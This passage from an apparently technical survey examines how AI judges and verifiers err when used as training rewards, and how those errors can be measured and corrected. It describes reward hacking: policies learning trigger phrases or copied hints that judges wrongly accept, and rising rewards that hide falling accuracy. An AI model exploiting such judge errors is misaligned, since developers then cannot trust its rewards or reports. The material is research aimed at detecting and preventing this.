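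Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, chose a different checker for each type of answer because no checker was best for all of them. For example, a numerical checker was right on every answer with units but on only 75% of those ending in a period, where a language-model verifier was right on 87%. The combined checker was 97.1% accurate, but only on the 56% of answers that the chosen checkers had scored. Xin also used the same labelled answers to choose the checkers and to test them, which makes the accuracy look higher than it would be on new answers. Xin did not run a training experiment with the combined checker.

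### Triggers outside every category

A per-category breakdown can only reveal errors that are concentrated in some of its categories. Suppose a judge accepts any answer with a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in 1% of the untrained policy's wrong answers, spread evenly across subjects, languages and difficulty levels. The phrase adds at most one percentage point to the false-accept rate in each category, so none of these breakdowns would reveal the problem. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, triggers as ordinary as the word "python" or a three-word phrase made training collapse, and no standard list of categories would have included them.

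An automatic search for suspicious phrases can produce many false alarms. Suppose someone labels 1,000 wrong answers from the untrained policy, and the judge accepts 30% of them. A dangerous phrase appears in three of the 1,000 answers, and the judge accepts all three. By chance, the judge would also accept all three answers for 2.7% of the harmless phrases that appear three times. If there are 10,000 such phrases, about 270 will look as suspicious as the dangerous one.

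CaLLM's search for unnamed groups has the same problem, because its guarantee weakens for rare groups. It may catch broad habits, such as padding, more reliably than a phrase the policy has barely started to use.

Triggers that nobody thought to list become easier to find once training has begun, because the policy uses a phrase more often as it learns to exploit it. Comparing the failures the judge accepts now with those it accepted earlier can then reveal the phrase, but only after the policy has started to exploit it.

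### How many labels does each category need?

Small categories produce misleading error rates. If the false-accept rate is $p$ and each example is independent, the number of bad examples needed for a 95% margin of error of $m$ is about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

Measuring a rate near 30% to within 5 points takes about 320 bad examples in each category. A margin of 10 points takes only about 80, but then a measured rate of 30% could mean a true rate anywhere from 20% to 40%.

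Only failures count toward this total, so if the policy succeeds on 80% of a category's tasks, finding 320 failures means labelling about 1,600 attempts. Labelling is especially slow for computer-using agents. Sun and colleagues needed about 800 hours to label roughly 1,000 runs, of which 57% were failures. At that pace and failure rate, finding 320 failures would take about 450 hours for a single category.

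Comparing categories is even harder. If the false-accept rates of two categories each have a margin of error of 5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 7. With 20 categories, on average one of the 95% intervals will miss the true rate, so the most extreme result is often partly due to chance.

Sampling several attempts at the same prompt helps less than it seems to, because the checker's errors on them are correlated. With the correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier, which Xin measured on about 25,000 math problems, eight attempts provide only as much information as

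$$\frac{8}{1+7\times 0.53}\approx 1.7$$

independent ones. If the same correlation held among the bad attempts in a category, the 320 examples would become about 1,500. Using one attempt from each of 320 prompts would avoid the problem.

The correlation also varied by type of answer, from close to zero for answers with units to 0.09 for answers with trailing whitespace and 0.59 for symbolic expressions. Using the same sample size for every category would therefore give much more precise results for some than for others.

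A rate of zero in a small category is especially easy to misread. In Zhang's audit, one task had no false accepts, but later more than half of its rewarded attempts were false accepts. The untrained model had passed the original tests on that task only four times in 16 samples, and zero false accepts out of four is consistent with a true rate as high as 60%. Two similar tasks with the other models had only one passing sample each. The programs written during training exposed 74 leaky tasks that had been classified as clean in the audit. To be 95% confident that a false-accept rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 bad examples with no false accepts.

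### Error rates move as the policy changes

Even a precise breakdown describes the judge's errors on only one set of outputs. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B as a judge of math solutions, and it rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. A breakdown by subject would have put both sets of solutions in the same category and hidden the difference.

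Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason by examining the solutions. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to spot. Strong models tend to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, which produces a well-organized solution with a wrong answer. Judges also accepted slightly more of the correct solutions as the models that wrote them got stronger, so they became more lenient toward both correct and incorrect solutions.

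Zhang found something similar with newer models. This part of the study used a measure called AUC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen correct program a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. All of the wrong programs had passed the original tests:

| Judge | Wrong programs from the small trained policy | Wrong programs from the judge itself |
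|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.79 | 0.64 |

When Zhang had each judge score the other's programs, the results were just as poor as when the judges scored their own, with AUCs from 0.59 to 0.64. The poor results therefore seem less likely to come from a bias toward their own programs than from the difficulty of judging programs by stronger models. However, the sets of programs also differed in other ways, and the test covered only two judges on basic Python tasks.

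These comparisons are between different models, not stages of one training run, so they don't show that a judge's error rates must drift this far during training. The share of false accepts stayed flat in Zhang's own training runs, but in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments it rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps for some errors.

A judge's false-accept rate within a category can drift even if the judge treats each kind of output as before. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of blatant mistakes and 70% of near misses. If 80% of the policy's mistakes are blatant and the rest are near misses, the false-accept rate is 18%. Once training has removed most of the blatant mistakes and 80% of those remaining are near misses, the rate rises to 57%.

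Calibrated probabilities can go out of date even faster, since they depend on the success rate as well as the error rates. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good work and 30% of bad work:

| Policy's success rate | Share of accepted work that is good |
|---|---|
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 92% |

If developers calibrate the judge when the policy succeeds half the time, they will assign a 0.75 probability of being correct to any answer it accepts. That estimate is far too high on hard problems where the policy succeeds only 20% of the time, and too low once the policy's success rate has improved to 80%. This may explain part of the overconfidence Agnihotri and Kapoor found on hard problems.

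Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and breaking the final results down by category. Measuring only at the end would reveal drift too late to prevent its effects, but every extra check needs new labels. At 320 failures per category, checking ten categories three times would take 9,600 labelled failures. Most developers will have to settle for fewer categories, less precise error rates or fewer checks.

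## How can a lean be corrected, and is a strict judge safer?

Evaluators can correct a reported success rate with a short formula if they know the judge's error rates on the outputs it graded. Applying the formula to training rewards helps much less, because it doesn't change how the attempts at each prompt are ranked. To stop a policy from exploiting an error, developers need labels that show which accepted outputs are wrong. A strict judge is safer if its strictness removes the errors that the policy can exploit, or if the policy is trained to imitate whatever the judge accepts. Otherwise, it can be worse than a lenient judge.

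### Correcting a reported success rate

As before, let $a$ be the judge's false-accept rate, $b$ its false-reject rate and $s$ the true success rate. The judge accepts a share $V=a+Js$ of the work, so

$$s=\frac{V-a}{J}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. If a judge accepts 60% of answers, with a false-accept rate of 20% and a false-reject rate of 10%, then J is 0.7 and the corrected success rate is (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 57%. The regression that Jain and colleagues used on code feedback extends the idea to 14 judges at once.

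The corrected figure is less certain than the reported one. Dividing by J magnifies any sampling error, and the two error rates are themselves estimates. If the judge grades $n$ runs, and the error rates come from separate samples of $m_{\text{bad}}$ bad and $m_{\text{good}}$ good runs, the standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{n}+(1-s)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_{\text{bad}}}+s^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m_{\text{good}}}}.$$

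With 1,000 judged runs, the reported 60% has a 95% margin of error of 3 points. Correcting the 60% with error rates measured on 100 bad and 100 good runs raises the margin to 8 points, so the true rate could be from 49% to 65%. Judging more runs hardly helps, because the uncertainty in the error rates alone contributes almost 7 points.

Hand-labelling a random 200 of the 1,000 runs would give a margin of error of about 7 points without a judge. The formula is therefore most useful when an evaluator measures the error rates once and reuses them for many systems, which is also when the rates are most likely to be wrong.

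Suppose the next agent is stronger and its failures are more convincing, so the judge accepts 50% of them instead of 20%. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the judge reports 82%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 89%, which is 9 points too high, when the raw figure was only 2 points too high. The impossible 104% success rate for GPT-5 on WebVoyager came from reusing error rates in this way. A rate above 100% is clearly wrong, but 89% looks reasonable, so the mistake is harder to notice. The remedy is to label a sample of outputs from each system.

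### Why the same formula does little for rewards

El Mansouri and colleagues apply this formula to each verdict during training. If $\tilde r$ is the judge's reward, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-a}{J}.$$

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones, the corrected reward is +1.14 for an accepted attempt and −0.29 for a rejected one. As long as the errors are random, correct attempts then average 1 and wrong ones 0, the same rewards an error-free judge would give.

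But every accepted attempt still gets the same reward. Suppose the judge accepts two of eight attempts, one that is correct and one that is wrong but contains "Certainly". The correction raises both rewards from 1 to 1.14, but GRPO's normalization gives both an advantage of +1.73, the same as without the correction, so the policy learns to include "Certainly" just as fast.

El Mansouri and colleagues point out that GRPO cancels any rescaling of this kind. They instead divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards, which they get by calculating the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part added by the judge's random errors. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the correction remains as a multiplication by 1/J.

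Either way, the correction restores the strength of the signal but not the order of the attempts. With Dr. GRPO, a developer may not even need the error rates, because trying a few smaller KL penalties could have the same effect. The researchers used one pair of rates for all prompts, so the correction multiplies the whole reward term by a constant. Apart from the overall step size, this is the same as leaving the rewards alone and multiplying the KL penalty by J. This fits their theory, in which random errors lower the final accuracy because the penalty outweighs a weakened reward.

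These are some of their results for Dr. GRPO on grade-school math. With a perfect checker, Qwen reached 74.3% and Llama 65.7%.

| Policy | Source of errors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random, 20% false accepts and 30% false rejects | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random, 10% false accepts and 20% false rejects | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 70.9% | 73.2% |
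| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 52.5% | 59.2% |

The correction helped in every comparison El Mansouri and colleagues published for Dr. GRPO, although the gains on programming problems were only 0.1 and 1.5 points. Oddly, Llama did 5 points better with corrected noisy rewards than with a perfect checker. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but chance could also explain the result. In a test with ordinary GRPO, they applied the formula without changing the normalization. By their argument this should make no difference, yet accuracy was 72.8% with the formula and 76.5% without it. The full correction reached 79.1%, a gain of 2.7 points, which is smaller than the gap between the two supposedly equivalent methods.

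The method needs both error rates, which the researchers measured on about 1,500 labelled examples. Misestimating them isn't very dangerous, since it mostly changes the size of the updates.

Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) developed two corrections for the same problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, the "backward" correction requires both error rates and gets noisier as J shrinks, while the "forward" correction requires only the false-reject rate. To see why one rate can be enough, suppose an accepted attempt scores $b$, the false-reject rate, and a rejected one scores $b-1$. A correct attempt then averages zero and a wrong one averages −J, so training makes wrong attempts less likely whatever the false-accept rate, as long as J is positive.

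To estimate the false-reject rate during training, Cai and colleagues send about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. Xu and colleagues also recheck rejections, using TinyV, but they use the result to change the verdict. Cai and colleagues found that both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and that models learned faster with the forward one, which also handled heavy noise better. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

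All these corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an attempt is correct. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when the correction used the true error rates. They also note that nobody has tested either team's method against false accepts that a policy can exploit. The algebra gives little reason to expect the methods to work in that case, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts still scores the same as a correct one.

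### Correcting the update with audits

Changing the order of the attempts requires information that the judge's verdicts don't contain. Moya and colleagues prove this for judges that accept every correct output. Suppose two training runs have the same verdicts, but every accepted output is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. Everything the developer can record, including the outputs, rewards and gradients, is identical in both runs. No monitor that relies only on this record can distinguish them, and no correction based on it is guaranteed to reduce wrong outputs without also reducing correct ones. A developer can use knowledge of the task to distinguish the runs, for instance by ruling out some accepted answers as obviously wrong.

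They also work out when a rising reward hides falling quality. Let $V$ be the share of outputs that the judge accepts and $w$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. True accuracy is then $V(1-w)$, and in their idealized model of training it falls while the reward rises whenever

$$V\dot w>(1-w)\dot V,$$

where the dots mean rates of change. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the wrong share rises from 30% to 50%, accuracy falls from 42% to 40%. If the wrong share had risen only to 40%, accuracy would have improved to 48%.

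Their remedy, *projected audit correction*, uses true labels for some of the accepted outputs. The obvious approach would be to push the policy away from the accepted outputs that the audit finds to be wrong. But correct and wrongly accepted outputs often have a lot in common, so this can make correct outputs less likely too. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the push that would change the overall acceptance rate:

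$$u=-\lambda\left(h-\frac{h\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right).$$

Here $g$ is the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, $h$ is the direction that makes the audited wrong outputs more likely, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The policy follows $g+u$ instead of $g$.

Since $u$ is at right angles to $g$, acceptance keeps growing at the same rate for the moment. So if every correct output is accepted, any probability the correction removes from wrongly accepted outputs must go to correct ones. For example, if acceptance rises by 1 point while wrongly accepted outputs fall by 2, correct outputs must rise by 3.

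Moya and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct responses (30%), copied hints (30%) and responses that the verifier rejects (40%). After 20 rounds of training, the results on test prompts were:

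| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.2% |
| With the correction, auditing a quarter of accepted outputs | 95.2% |
| With the correction, auditing all accepted outputs | 97.2% |

The verifier accepted 99.4% of the GRPO policy's outputs, so the reward gave no hint of the problem.

The result from auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs matters more than the result from auditing all of them. This verifier never rejects a correct answer, so auditing every accepted output reveals the true reward, and a developer could train on that instead. Even auditing a quarter requires many labels, about 64 per step, because each step has 256 attempts and the verifier accepts nearly all of them.

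This exploit was also easy to catch because it was the same trick on every prompt. The policy had learned it before training began, so even a small audit would contain many examples. The same audit would contain far fewer examples of a trigger that appears in 1% of outputs. The researchers warn that with sparse audits, the estimated correction can be noisy enough to push in the wrong direction.

The guarantee also depends on the judge making no false rejects. If it makes some, the correct outputs it rejects can disappear faster than those it accepts become more common, so overall accuracy can fall even as the correction removes wrong outputs. This matters more for AI judges than for the verifier in the experiment, because AI judges usually make both false accepts and false rejects.

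### When strictness helps

Published advice conflicts on how strict a judge should be. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that developers "bias pessimistic when forced to choose", because the optimistic verifiers in their experiments got hacked while the pessimistic ones mostly just weakened learning. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues advise maximizing J. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found false rejects more harmful than false accepts, and Plesner and colleagues say their results don't establish a general preference. Most of this advice is right in some circumstances, depending on the type of error and how the training method uses each verdict.

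If the errors are random, J matters most. Suppose a judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones is replaced with one that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 50% of correct ones. J falls from 0.7 to 0.45, and the weaker signal will usually outweigh the benefit of fewer false accepts. At equal J, theory suggests that false accepts do more harm on prompts where the policy usually fails, and false rejects on prompts where it usually succeeds. So Mitsuhashi and colleagues' conclusion could hold for a policy that is already good at its task, though their evidence for it is weak.

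Removing a false accept that the policy can exploit can be worth some loss in J. Gumbsch and colleagues rewrote the instruction for placing a can, which lowered J slightly but led to a better policy because the judge no longer accepted the task before it was finished. This result is the strongest support for Arunkumar and colleagues' advice.

But a judge can become much stricter without rejecting the outputs that matter. Suppose it scores 100 answers, of which 20 are correct, 4 are wrong but use a trick that gets a very high score, and 76 are wrong in ordinary ways. The developer then raises the pass mark:

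| | Low pass mark | High pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Wrong answers with the trick accepted | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Other wrong answers accepted | 15 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
| False-accept rate | 24% | 5% |
| Signed gap | +19 points | −11 points |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 51% | 56% |

The judge has gone from optimistic to pessimistic, and both its false-accept rate and its precision have improved. Yet the trick has become more attractive. With the low pass mark, a correct answer and the trick both earned a reward of 1. With the high one, a correct answer earns 0.25 on average and the trick still earns 1, so training now favors the trick over solving the problem. (The policy might escape by learning to write correct answers in the form that passes, if there is one.)

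The strict judge also has to accept something, unless the policy has another source of reward, as the agents had in Huang, Liu and colleagues' games.

The training method matters because some methods use only one kind of verdict. Strict judges, such as the one with a 0.8 confidence threshold in VLAW, suit training that imitates only accepted attempts, because a false reject just discards an attempt. ZeroGUI uses unanimous voting for a similar reason, although it also trains on rejected attempts.

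The opposite is true if training uses only rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances aren't. Unit tests are a typical example, because a program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. The paper's method, NOPO, makes rejected attempts less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. A lenient judge suits this method well, as long as the work the judge rejects really is bad.

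This doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the judge. Making rejected outputs less likely makes other outputs more likely, including some that the judge wrongly accepts. NOPO limits this effect by no longer pushing down a rejected output once the policy is much less likely to produce it than the starting model was. It also multiplies each update by the share of the group's attempts that the judge accepted. If the only accepted attempt out of eight is a false accept, the group therefore gets a weight of one-eighth, whereas in GRPO it can cause a very large update.

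Xu and colleagues measured how often a policy solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Across five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 52.9% with NOPO and 48.9% with GRPO, and Qwen3-8B averaged 52.1% and 48.3%. These figures don't show how often a single answer is right.

They also provide little evidence about AI judges, because four of the five benchmarks used unit tests or fixed rules. On the fifth, OlympiadBench, the policy's base model checked the solutions for errors. About 96% of Qwen3-4B's rejections were correct, but it caught only 12.5% of the wrong solutions, and 46% of the solutions it accepted were wrong. On OlympiadBench, NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with the 4B model and 0.5 points lower with the 8B model.

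### Getting stricter by looking harder

Raising a pass mark makes a judge stricter without giving it any new information. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead check a proof several times and reject it if any check finds an error.

This works because a judge often misses a real flaw in a proof but rarely reports one in a correct proof. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding a real flaw and a 3% chance of reporting a false one, and the checks are independent. If any reported error is enough to reject the proof, seven checks raise the chance of catching the flaw to 92% and the chance of rejecting a correct proof to 19%. A majority vote would catch the flaw only 13% of the time, which is worse than a single check. In the paper's comparison, majority voting made almost no difference, while rejecting on any error kept improving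 the results as the number of checks increased.

They tried three ways to arrange the checks. The simplest repeats the same check on the whole proof. Another splits the proof into short chunks and checks each one closely. The most effective, which they call progressive, checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. This saves work because it catches obvious mistakes early and examines only the remaining proofs in detail.

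On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini had these results:

| | One check | Progressive, up to seven checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Flawed proofs rejected | About 66% | 81.6% |
| J | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The extra checks cut the false-accept rate from about 34% to 18% but raised the false-reject rate from 8% to 15%. They also raised J, which the "aggressive" prompt for judging research proposals did not do on average. Weaker models usually improved more at catching errors but also rejected more correct proofs.

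These checks require considerable compute. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when it answered directly, using the equivalent of 129,000 output tokens. When it could revise its proofs in response to progressive checking, it scored 22 and used 985,000. Repeating the whole-proof check 12 times gave a score of 17 and used 1,310,000. The exam has only six problems, so the scores are a rough guide.

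This kind of strictness makes sense when someone is choosing which proof to trust, since a false reject means making another attempt and a false accept means relying on a wrong proof. Huang and colleagues suggest using the method in training too, but they didn't test this. It would help most with flaws that the judge catches some of the time. If each check catches a flaw only 2% of the time, seven checks would still miss it 87% of the time, and a policy could learn to produce it.

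The measured false-reject rate may also make the strict judge look worse than it is. The researchers reviewed a sample of proofs that the human graders had marked correct but the progressive method had rejected:

| Judge | Proofs reviewed | Judge was wrong | Minor error in the proof | Critical error in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
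| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

In 27 of the 50 apparent false rejects from the three stronger models, the model had found a critical error that the graders missed. If half of GPT-5-mini's apparent false rejects were right, as in this sample, its false-reject rate would be about 8% instead of 15%. Some of the single check's apparent false rejects were probably right too, so the extra checks may still have added real false rejects.

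The reviewers started from the judge's stated objections, which may have made those objections more convincing, as may have happened when annotators reread web-agent runs alongside a verifier's reasons. The review also covered only apparent false rejects, so it could reveal labels that were too generous but not ones that were too harsh. Even so, the result differs greatly from that for Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose apparent false rejects were nearly all real mistakes by the model. The same strict procedure can therefore expose bad labels when used with one model and reject good proofs when used with another.
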